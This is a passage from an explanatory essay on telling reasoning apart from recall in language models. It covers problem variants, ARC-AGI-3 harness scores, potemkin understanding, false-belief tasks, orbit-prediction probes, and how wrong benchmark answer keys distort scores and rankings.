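Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened their problems one clause at a time. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24, and another takes 25% off bills above $10, which reduces it to $18. A solver who understands the shorter problem knows enough to solve the longer ones, but a model that depends on similar examples should do much worse as the problems get longer, because there are fewer examples to match.

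Genuine calculation also becomes less accurate as problems get longer. If a solver gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes four steps without error 81% of the time and eight steps 66% of the time. A falling score is therefore evidence of recall only if it falls faster than this compounding predicts. The Gemma model's score fell at an increasing rate, from 79.1% to 68.1% to 41.8%, and Mirzadeh and colleagues take such acceleration as a sign of pattern matching. They also acknowledge that an extra clause may add more than one step. The discount, for example, needs both a comparison and a percentage. o1-preview's score hardly changed, so the smaller model's limitation on these problems is not common to all language models. The section on failures covers further problems with puzzles that grow much longer.

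### Environments with unknown rules

A more ambitious design withholds the rule. In François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a stored answer to one is useless on the next. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grid pairs with interactive environments in which the solver must discover the rules by acting. If the environments are really new, a system that relies only on recall should score near zero.

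That result held for only a short time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that no leading model scored above 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026 (*ARC-AGI-3*), although humans can solve all the environments. In September it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, in which OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software around the model during the test. On the same day, the model scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

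Suppose a believer and a sceptic had agreed in advance that a score of 90% would count in the believer's favour. Both could now claim victory. The standard harness may have made the model lose track of its own discoveries, so that 62.7% understates its reasoning, as an exam without scrap paper understates a student's. Or OpenAI's features may have contributed to the result, in which case 99.9% measures the model and the software together. The two scores alone don't show which explanation is right. Switching the features off one at a time would help, as would giving other models equivalent ones. Until someone does that, the 99.9% supports the claim that Astra can solve these environments with this support, and the 62.7% is the fair figure for comparing it with other models.

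Neither score shows that the design prevented recall. Developers can train on environments of the same kind, as competitors did with artificial data for the earlier puzzles, and a tester who can't see the training data can't tell how new an environment was to the model. The rise from 0.50% does refute any claim that language models are incapable of such tasks.

Bertolazzi and colleagues turned Wason's game into a test of this kind. They avoided numbers because models have very likely read about 2, 4, 6. The player sees three things from a narrow category, such as three vertebrates, and has up to 20 turns to discover the broader hidden category, in this case "animal". Over 100 games, GPT-5.2-Chat found the category 75% of the time, and the best model without reasoning training found it 41% of the time. The models that mostly proposed examples fitting their current guess did worst. A second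 copy of each model judged the proposals, sometimes wrongly, but Bertolazzi and colleagues found no clear effect of those errors on success.

### What a result is worth

How far a set of variants moves the odds depends on what each explanation predicted. Take 40 variants, and suppose that reasoning predicts 95% correct and recall predicts 60%. The model gets 38 right and 2 wrong. The likelihood ratio is then

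(0.95/0.60)³⁸ × (0.05/0.40)² ≈ 600,000

so the result multiplies the odds on reasoning by about 600,000. If both explanations predict 95% on the original items, the ratio there is 1.

Such a large ratio should arouse suspicion, because it depends heavily on the 60% figure. If the system is recalling a stored recipe that handles 85% of the variants, the same 38 correct answers give a ratio of only about 8, and at 90% it falls to about 2. Testers seldom know the right percentage for a system with hidden training data, so they should report the ratio for several percentages.

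The formula also assumes the items are independent. If the 40 variants come from four templates, and the model gets either all ten versions of a template right or all ten wrong, then 40 correct answers provide only as much evidence as four independent ones. The ratio is (0.95/0.60)⁴, or about 6. Adding new templates therefore provides much more evidence than changing the numbers in existing ones.

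A middling score can favour one explanation over the other even when it fits neither well. With 32 correct out of 40, the ratio favours recall by about 7 to 1, but a score that far from the prediction had less than a 1% chance under either explanation. The sensible conclusion is that the model does something else, perhaps working out some items and recalling others, as GPT-4 seems to have done in base 9. Mayo objects to relying on the ratio alone for this reason.

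### Controls

These calculations assume that the variants differ from the originals only in the way intended. The most useful check is to give the same variants to people. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary as the models do, but they give no scores for schoolchildren. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse under altered rules if rushed, but would recover with enough time. With human scores, we could subtract the drop that people also show. If careful adults lost 20 points to the irrelevant clauses, only about 12 of the 32 points GPT-4o lost would need a special explanation. Human answers would also help identify bad items. For example, an even split between $60 and $39 would mean that the question about the loaves is ambiguous.

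Testers need to check difficulty separately. They can use control problems like the one about the number of girls. Wu and colleagues chose their number bases partly to control for difficulty, and included common ones such as base 8 alongside rarer ones such as base 9. Testers can also make the variant easier than the original, so that difficulty can't explain a drop in score. Mirzadeh and colleagues made such a set by removing one clause from each problem. The Gemma model scored 84.4% on it, against 87% on the longer originals. We would expect a drop if the model relied on recall, but this one is well within the noise for a hundred items.

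Most models generate text partly at random, so one wrong answer may be a chance error. Running each item thirty times distinguishes a model that makes occasional errors on every item from one that always fails on a particular pair of numbers.

Finally, both sides should agree on the thresholds before anyone runs the test. For the 40 independent variants above, they might agree that 35 or more correct answers count for reasoning, 29 or fewer count for recall, and anything in between counts against both predictions. A model that is right 95% of the time reaches 35 with a probability of 98.6%, and one that is right 60% of the time does so about once in 7,000 tests. The agreement should also name the harness and list the templates, so that nobody can drop inconvenient templates later.

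## Testing for understanding

A model that has memorized the procedure for adding fractions could pass every variant described so far and still not understand fractions, at least in some senses of the word. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system, such as a language model, and a target, such as fractions, and set out several options for what that relation could be. A machine can therefore understand something on one account and not on another, as Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

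Ability-based accounts of understanding require a system to use a concept correctly across many contexts. Behavioural tests can measure this directly, as long as the tester specifies which contexts count.

On model-based accounts, understanding a subject requires a usable internal model of it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) requires this model to track real regularities, connect to the subject through stable "bridge principles", and support reliable predictions. An underground map has these features, because its lines correspond to tunnels by a fixed convention and a traveller can plan routes with it. Behaviour can test for such a model indirectly. For example, we can close a station and see whether a traveller finds another route, which they could do with the map but not with memorized directions alone.

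On a third group of accounts, understanding requires a connection between words and the world, which philosophers call grounding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating models as human, reports Yildirim and Paul's proposal that models have only "instrumental knowledge", statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts. Behavioural tests can hardly test this proposal, since it already allows for useful predictions.

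*The Grounding Gap* (2026) comes closest to a decisive test of understanding. It compares the properties that 21 models and people list for abstract concepts. The models mentioned internal states, such as feelings, less often than people did, and larger models were no closer to people. But a model trained to imitate the human lists would pass without any new contact with the world. John Searle's Chinese room argument, which a later section covers, implies that no behaviour could settle whether a model understands.

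### Stating a concept and using it

Teachers often infer understanding from a good definition. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask when that inference is justified. In their opening example, GPT-4o explains the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, writes lines that don't fit it, and then correctly judges that they don't rhyme.

Their answer starts from the ways in which people misunderstand things. Let X be all the statements and examples relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function f that labels each member of X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. People hold only a limited set of interpretations, F_h. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

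if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Suppose some people think a haiku's lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and everyone else thinks they have 5, 8 and 5. Asking for the length of the second line is then a keystone, because any person who answers "seven" has the right idea of a haiku. A model might answer "seven" but interpret haiku in some other way that leads to wrong answers on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin's sham villages.

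The study tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined a concept, and the definition served as the keystone. The model then classified examples of the concept, generated an example under constraints, and edited an example so that it did or didn't fit. To limit contamination, some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training ended.

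The potemkin rate is the share of these later questions that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it defined correctly. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate for that task. A score of 1 on that task is therefore equivalent to guessing.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 27.5% |
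| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The classification rate is the worst of the three only because it was doubled. Results varied a lot by domain. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of the generation or editing tasks on psychological biases. Each of these figures comes from at most 11 answers.

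Some failures may be due to the test items. One constraint for symmetric games requires that no number appear twice among the two players' payoffs, which is impossible because both players in a symmetric game receive the same payoff whenever they choose the same action. This error affects at most 7 of the 224 generated answers, so it can't explain the overall failure rate. Other constraints are possible to meet but hard. A person who understands Pareto optimality might well fail to build a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses).

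The study doesn't measure a human baseline and only gives examples of mistakes its authors think people wouldn't make. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorize definitions to pass exams without deep understanding. If so, a definition isn't a keystone for people either, and the gap between stating and using a concept isn't unique to machines.

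Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They ran a simulation in which the keystone also included several correct classifications, which improved the results only modestly. But they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly, and a solver who is right 90% of the time gets ten in a row right only 35% of the time.

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* answers the objection better because it includes human scores. It tests physics concepts by representing them as abstract patterns on a grid. GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could describe and recognize the same concepts in words, but they lagged behind people by about 40% on the grids. This makes it less likely that the gap between stating a concept and using it is just one that people ordinarily show too, at least for those models and that format.

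Comparing a model with itself is another way around the missing baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether the item was an example. On a scale where 1 is chance, inconsistency was 0.64 for GPT-4o but only 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.03 for o3-mini. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, though, since DeepSeek-R1 still differed from the answer key on nearly a quarter of the classification questions. It may have a stable misunderstanding of some concepts, or the benchmark's examples may be harder or less clear than the ones it produced.

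Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write new questions about a concept, answer them and grade the answers. The models' grades differed from the expected ones 31% of the time, which they double to give a rate of 0.62. They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, reasoning that even a wrong grade for a right answer shows that the grader is confused. But a grader that rejects too readily will mark down right answers even about concepts it has grasped. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), a study of six models, found them much better at spotting mistakes in definitions than at confirming correct ones, and suggests that models have a bias towards rejection.

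The study's firmest result is that, for these models, correctly defining a concept was poor evidence of using it correctly. This result doesn't depend on a comparison with people. A tester who wants to know whether a model can use a concept has to give it tasks that require using the concept.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether someone can recognize another person's mistaken belief. In one example, a woman finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside, and the solver must say what she thinks is in it. The correct answer is chocolate, because she has only the label to go on. A solver that keeps track of the bag's contents but not her beliefs would answer popcorn. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced false-belief tasks in 1983 to study when children learn that other people can be mistaken, which according to Keller and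 Eisenmann happens between the ages of four and six. The broader ability to track what others think is called theory of mind.

Since the standard task is in textbooks, a model might answer "chocolate" from memory. A variant with a transparent bag separates the two explanations.

| What the solver does | Opaque bag | Transparent bag |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the woman's belief | Chocolate | Popcorn |
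| Reports the contents | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Repeats the textbook answer | Chocolate | Chocolate |

Only a solver that tracks the belief gets both right, apart from luck and mixtures of the other two strategies.

Keller and Eisenmann recount two tests of whether language models have theory of mind. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, so GPT-4 could not have recalled the exact items. It solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the standard tasks, such as making the bag transparent, and found many cases in which GPT-3.5 passed the original and failed the altered version. He concluded that such models probably don't have theory of mind. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since Kosinski's best result came from a newer model. But Ullman's variants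 undermined the inference that a model has theory of mind because it passes the standard tasks.

Pi and colleagues later found that many of the errors on the altered tasks came from a gap in the model's knowledge of the world. To get the transparent bag right, a solver must track the woman's belief and also infer that she can see the popcorn. When Pi and colleagues stated such consequences outright, many of the errors disappeared. So at least some of the failures count against the auxiliary assumption that the model can work out what people see through transparent objects.

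The repair makes a pass less informative, though, because a solver can now answer "popcorn" by copying the word from the statement that the woman can see popcorn. A tester could avoid this by adding one more event. The bag is labelled "chocolate", the woman sees popcorn through the plastic, and after she leaves somebody replaces the popcorn with nuts. A solver that tracks her belief will answer "popcorn", one that reports the contents will answer "nuts", and one that repeats the textbook answer will answer "chocolate".

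In their 2026 survey, Song and colleagues report that GPT-4o and o1-mini can solve many standard tests but become unreliable when the wording changes slightly. Both models date from 2024, so this weakness may not carry over to the models of 2026. The survey also reports that even leading models do significantly worse than people on tests where beliefs change during a conversation, and that models have trouble predicting what someone will do from what that person believes.

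### Prediction and the structure behind the data

Kepler could predict the planets' positions, but Newton found laws that also applied to cannonballs and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ask whether a model trained to predict orbits has learned such general laws. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

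The model could predict accurately using either Kepler's geometry or Newton's mechanics. To find out which it uses, Vafa and colleagues study how it generalizes from very little new data. They call this method an inductive bias probe, after the term for a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others.

The probe is easier to follow on a simpler problem. A counter starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and the model receives only sequences of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state.

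1. The tester gives each position a random label, 0 or 1, and makes a small dataset of move sequences with their labels.
2. The tester trains a copy of the model on this dataset, then repeats both steps with new random labels until there are 100 copies.
3. Every copy predicts labels for the same unseen sequences.
4. The tester checks whether sequences that end at the same position get the same label from each copy, and whether sequences that end at different positions often get different ones.

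Two scores summarize the result:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)
D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Both scores are needed because a model that labels everything 0 does perfectly on the first and fails the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Their transformer always named a legal next move on the five-position line, but it scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

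For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The labels are simple functions of this state. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

Next they tested whether the transformer had learned the force law. Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its sun proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They trained the transformer further on known forces and had it predict the rest. A program then searched for a short formula that matched the transformer's predictions. In five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the oracle made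 the predictions, the same search found Newton's law every time.

This control shows that the formula search works and that the known forces were enough for a learner that already has the state, but not that a learner could get the state from the orbits. A light planet's mass, for example, barely affects its path. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by revealing two forces from every test system and, in another experiment, by using pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the transformer still failed. The strange formulas establish only that the transformer's predictions didn't follow Newton's law. They shouldn't be taken as laws it had learned, since a search for a neat formula in poor predictions will return something odd.

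The training data may explain why. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every path was an ellipse of the kind Kepler described, which a purely geometric rule could predict. Similarly, models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, so they had recovered about as much of the board as their task required. That partial knowledge still helped when Vafa and colleagues trained the Othello transformer to judge which player had more pieces. It was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for a transformer that hadn't first learned to predict moves.

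The orbit model had 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained only on orbits. Its failure refutes the claim that accurate prediction guarantees discovery of the underlying law. It is much weaker evidence about large general models, which have read physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving each the orbits from five solar systems with ten known force values per system. Most of the predictions were poor. But the models weren't told that the values were forces, so a model that knew Newton's law could fail by not recognizing that it applied. The full probe was too expensive, and it requires retraining that outsiders couldn't do on these models. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa said the question was only "have they done it so far?" This experiment is too small to answer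 that for general models.

Early results from *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) suggest that an AI system can pass a prediction test without discovering the underlying law, and vice versa. In simulated worlds with an altered law of drag, a system passed the prediction test in all five runs but found the correct exponent in only one. With altered gravity, it found roughly the right exponent in four of five runs but passed the long-range prediction test in only one. The experiment was far from complete, so these counts are weak evidence of how often this happens. They do mean that a tester who wants to know whether a system has found the law should ask for the law as well as predictions.

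### Whether understanding comes in degrees

Ullman infers from a system's failures on test variants that it has no theory of mind. This follows only if a system either has the ability as people do or lacks it altogether. Keller and Eisenmann accept that the argument is valid with this premise but reject the premise, because such abilities vary even among people. To use Kosinski's comparison, adults are better than six-year-olds at working out what others think, but nobody concludes that six-year-olds have no theory of mind.

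The definition of potemkin understanding also makes understanding all-or-nothing. If a system's interpretation f differs from the correct interpretation f* on a single example, the system doesn't understand the concept. By that standard, a poet who misjudges one borderline haiku doesn't understand haikus. The potemkin rate is more reasonable because it measures how often a model goes wrong.

If understanding comes in degrees, a single contrast with human performance can show where a model's understanding stops, but it can't refute the claim that the model has some. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes this view. It credits current models with "functional understanding in bounded domains" but denies them the kind that people get from experience. The philosopher Henk de Regt and his colleagues are studying whether a single benchmark could measure degrees of understanding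 in both people and machines, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt*.

A claim of degree needs to name a task and a success rate, as the claim about fractions did. For example, one could claim that DeepSeek-R1 classifies at least 90% of examples correctly when it has correctly defined the game-theory concept involved. Mancoridis and colleagues measured its accuracy at about 91%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so settling the claim would take a larger test.

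## How wrong answer keys change a result

A larger test narrows the margin of error around a score like DeepSeek-R1's 91%, but it doesn't correct for wrong reference answers. An item has a label error if its reference answer is wrong or its wording permits no single correct answer. A grader error occurs when the item and its reference answer are sound but the marking program fails to recognise a correct response. Grader errors distort a score in much the same way as label errors.

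### How errors get into a key

People who write answer keys make ordinary mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) quotes a school problem about 28 cookies divided equally among 14 bags. It asks how many bags there are, but the key gives 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

Experts make subtler mistakes. One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very hard specialist questions, is about a technique where one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The key's answer was less than 1, because the hardware produces slightly different numbers in the two roles. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed this to exactly 1, because the acceptance rule compares two probabilities that are identical in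 theory. The old answer is reasonable for real hardware, so the question's wording may be as much at fault as the key. People who correct keys can also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues found that an expert revising MMLU had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Other labels come from programs. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) studied, among others, benchmarks in which each item offers two or more responses to a request and the key marks one as the best. The most common source of error they found was a mechanical rule for choosing the best response. One benchmark was built by inserting a flaw into one response in each pair and marking that response as worse. But in some pairs the sound response is deliberately terse and the flawed one is detailed, so a reader could reasonably prefer the flawed one. In another benchmark, the preferred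 response on Japanese business etiquette claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

Designers also copy items from older benchmarks, including items with mistakes. Land and Bikel traced errors from GSM8K into later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants. Templates like those Mirzadeh and colleagues used carry the same risk, because one faulty original can produce fifty faulty versions.

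Some questions have no right answer because they contradict themselves or leave something out. In a GSM8K item that Vendrow and colleagues quote, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The question asks how many cows are then in eight stalls. The answer is 192 if there are ten stalls and 176 if there are twenty. A missing assumption is harder to spot in advanced physics, where a problem may depend on an unstated boundary condition. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, count an omission as an error only if the solver needs the assumption and can't infer it unambiguously from the problem. This rule is sensible because no question states every assumption.

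A correct key can also go out of date. For example, a key that gives the number of Saturn's known moons becomes wrong when astronomers find another. Zhai and colleagues have a category for problems that later theoretical results invalidate, but such problems were rare among the faulty items they repaired.

Finally, some designers make a benchmark harder by deleting the items that existing models get right. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) describes a filter that drops items whose labels weak classifiers can predict. In most cases, the filter removed more than half of the items in the first round. A model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong, so this kind of filtering tends to keep items with wrong keys.

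Suppose 30 of 1,000 items have wrong answer keys. The filtering model gets 90% of the other 970 items right and matches 2% of the wrong keys, so it fails 97 items with correct keys and about 29 with wrong ones. The filter keeps only the items the model fails, which raises the share with wrong keys from 3% to 23%.

### The score a faulty key produces

The same reasoning gives a formula for the score. Let e be the share of items with wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on sound items, and q the chance that it matches a wrong key. (The earlier formula for a single item used q for the chance that the key is wrong, which is e here.) The sound items contribute (1 − e)a to the score and the faulty items contribute eq, so the observed score is

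s = (1 − e)a + eq

Marked failures make up 1 − s of the test, and those on faulty items make up e(1 − q). Faulty items therefore account for e(1 − q)/(1 − s) of all marked failures. The table compares a strong and a weak model when a tenth of the keys are wrong and each model matches 2% of the wrong keys.

| | Strong model (a = 0.98) | Weak model (a = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 88.4% | 45.2% |
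| Marked failures | 11.6% | 54.8% |
| Marked failures on faulty items | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Share of failures due to the key | about 84% | about 18% |

An apparent failure by a strong model is weaker evidence of a real error than one by a weak model. Both models lose 9.8 points to the faulty key, but the strong model makes few errors of its own, so the key accounts for a larger share of its apparent failures. Even 18% overstates the key's share of the weak model's failures, because that model would probably have got about half of the faulty items wrong under a correct key too.

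Audits of real benchmarks show the same effect. Vendrow and colleagues gave two dozen models from 2024 and early 2025 a sample of 300 items from SVAMP, another set of school word problems. The models averaged 18.8 errors each before the team removed or corrected the faulty items and 4.3 afterwards, so faulty items accounted for 77% of the apparent errors. On GSM8K, they accounted for 48%. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reports that when models had to return data in a fixed format, many of their apparent errors were mistakes in the reference output.

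Ansari and colleagues likewise attribute most of the failures they audited to the benchmark or the grader. But on four of their six benchmarks, they audited only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt. The formula predicts that faulty items will be common among these questions, so their share of this sample doesn't show how common they are in the whole benchmark.

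Models still fail some items when the answer key is right. In one item that Vendrow and colleagues kept after cleaning, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested, including o3-mini, wrongly said that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. A tester who blamed every remaining failure on the key would miss this error.

The value of q also varies. It could plausibly be 2% when the question is clear but the key gives a wrong number, since a model could write many other numbers. It can be much higher for a badly worded question, because a model may interpret the question as its author did or may have seen the published answer. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in 27 of the 300 GSM8K items they checked. Fixing or removing these reduced the average model's errors only from 10.1 to 5.2, so the model must have matched the original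 key on about 22 of the 27, which puts q near 80%.

The figure seems to be much lower on HLE. The models that Zhai and colleagues tested scored between 8% and 20% on the items whose question or answer later needed repair, and between 43% and 52% after the repairs. The scores before the repairs are only a rough guide to q, because some repairs changed the wording but not the answer.

### How a worse model can win

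If two models match a key's wrong answers equally often, those errors lower both scores but leave the more accurate model ahead. The order can reverse when one model matches the wrong answers more often. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of items. Model A is right on 98% of the correctly keyed items and matches 2% of the wrong answers. Model B is right on 96% of the correctly keyed items and matches 30% of the wrong answers. Model B then scores 89.4% and Model A scores 88.4%, even though Model A is more accurate on the correctly keyed items.

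Model A: 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.884
Model B: 0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.894

Model B comes out a point ahead because it reproduces the key's mistakes. In general, B overtakes A when

e(q_B − q_A) > (1 − e)(a_A − a_B)

which happens here once more than about 6.7% of the keys are wrong. The closer two models are in real ability, the fewer wrong keys it takes to reverse them.

Land and Bikel found an unusually high q in one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B. Reward models score other models' responses, usually to guide training. This one agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. If 5% of a benchmark's labels were wrong, that difference would add two points to the model's score. Its training data may have included the benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it to this kind of benchmark. Land and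 Bikel say that no one can tell which from the model's responses alone.

Rankings on real benchmarks do change after corrections. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before revision and second from the top afterwards. The jump is less dramatic than it sounds, because most of the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested on the cleaned sample missed eight items or fewer, so two or three items could move a model many places. In *BenchMarker* (2026), which compares ten models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, dropping badly written items moved models by up to two places, more than dropping the same number of items at random.

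### The study of ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the problem widely known in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They examined ten popular test sets of images, text and audio, most of them used to test how well a program sorts items into categories. Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they worked in stages.

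1. A classifier predicted the label of each item without having trained on that item.
2. An algorithm compared the predictions with the given labels to estimate how often each category was mistaken for each other one.
3. It flagged the items on which the classifier most strongly preferred a different label.
4. Five crowd workers looked at each flagged item, or at each item in a random sample for the two largest sets. The item counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with the given label.

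The workers confirmed about half of the flagged items. The average error rate was 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10.12% for a set of quick drawings. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the items the algorithm hadn't flagged. When experts reviewed a sample from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, they found problems with 16% of the unflagged images. This suggests the total is closer to 20% than to the original estimate of 6%. Over half of the problem images fitted two labels, so the given label was defensible but not the only correct one.

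Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers. But the ranking changed greatly when they looked only at images whose wrong label they had been able to correct. NASNet, a large classifier, ranked first on these images by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small classifier, rose from last to first. Small models gain as such images make up more of the test. Once the share of these images rises from about 3% to 9%, ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, but someone choosing between them by their scores on the original labels would still pick ResNet-50.

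Part of the reversal is arithmetic, because a classifier that gives the wrong original label can't also give the corrected one. That doesn't explain why the large models matched the wrong labels more often. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the labellers' habitual mistakes, or that developers chose designs that happened to score well on the faulty labels, but they leave the cause open.

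The method may also have favoured some models. An image counted as correctable only if the workers preferred the label proposed by the flagging algorithm, which for ImageNet used the predictions of a ResNet-50. This may help explain why ResNet-50 came second on these images and a smaller version of the same design came first. People confirmed the label errors, so their existence doesn't depend on the choice of model, but the exact ranks might.

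### Random and systematic errors

Northcutt and colleagues found that most of the errors were systematic, meaning that they followed a pattern, such as a common misconception or a labeller's habit. For example, a labeller is more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player. Some models may share these patterns. Systematic errors can therefore give models different values of q and favour one model over another of equal ability. Random errors lower the scores of good models and compress the differences between them, but they don't favour any one of several equally able models, because no model is especially likely to match them.

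Wrong answer keys can also make one subject look harder than another. When Zhai and colleagues repaired HLE, the scores on the repaired items rose most in physics and in biology and medicine. Before the repairs, a reader could have taken the low physics scores for a weakness in the models.

Testers sometimes simulate errors to see whether their conclusions hold. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests how models handle harmful requests in different countries, flipped labels at random in 1,000 simulations, and the ranking of the models stayed largely stable. The simulated errors were in the grader's labels, but the same reasoning applies to errors in an answer key. As the benchmark's documentation notes, these results "do not rule out systematic bias", because randomly flipped labels favour no particular model.

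A larger test removes neither kind of distortion. What it does reduce is sampling error, the luck of which items the test happens to contain. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this luck inflated the winning score by more than a percentage point on 7 of 14 benchmarks, since the model in first place is usually one that was lucky. More items would help there. But if new items come from the same source and have the same share of wrong keys, the score settles at s instead of a, and the gap between them is

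s − a = −e(a − q)

The number of items doesn't appear in this formula, so the gap for the strong model in the table is 9.6 points whatever the size of the test. The standard error of the model's score is about 3.2 points with 100 items and about 0.3 with 10,000. The larger test would therefore make the tester almost certain that the score is between 87.8% and 89.0%, although the model gets 98% of the sound items right.

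Adding items to the test also makes the wrong ranking more likely. If the results for models A and B are independent, B wrongly ranks above A about 75% of the time with 1,000 items and almost 99% of the time with 10,000.

### The damage to a decisive test

Wrong keys do even more harm to a test designed to separate two explanations. Take the earlier test of 40 independent variants, on which reasoning predicts 95% correct and recall predicts 60%. With a clean key, 38 correct answers favour reasoning by about 600,000 to 1. Now suppose that 10% of the keys are wrong and that the model never matches a wrong one. A model that reasons should then get about 34 marks. A tester who trusts the key calculates

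(0.95/0.60)³⁴ × (0.05/0.40)⁶ ≈ 23

Scoring four correct answers as failures cut the ratio from 600,000 to 23. A correct answer multiplies the odds that the system is reasoning by about 1.6, while a failure divides them by 8, so each correct answer wrongly scored as a failure divides the ratio by almost 13.

The tester can do better by including the errors in the calculation. The chance of a mark is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 under reasoning and 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 under recall, so the ratio becomes

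(0.855/0.54)³⁴ × (0.145/0.46)⁶ ≈ 6,000

A failure now divides the odds by only about 3, because a wrong key could have caused it under either explanation. But the ratio from the same 34 marks depends on what share of the keys the tester assumes are wrong. It is about 800 at 5% and about 22,000 at 15%.

Wrong answer keys also make a good model more likely to miss a threshold agreed in advance. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time has the agreed 35 answers marked correct in about 47% of tests, compared with 98.6% when every key is correct.

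Systematic errors in the answer key could even make the results support the wrong explanation. If the person writing the key to the base-9 version of Natalia's sum adds in base 10 out of habit, the key will list 72 instead of 73, and a model that recites the original answer will be marked correct.

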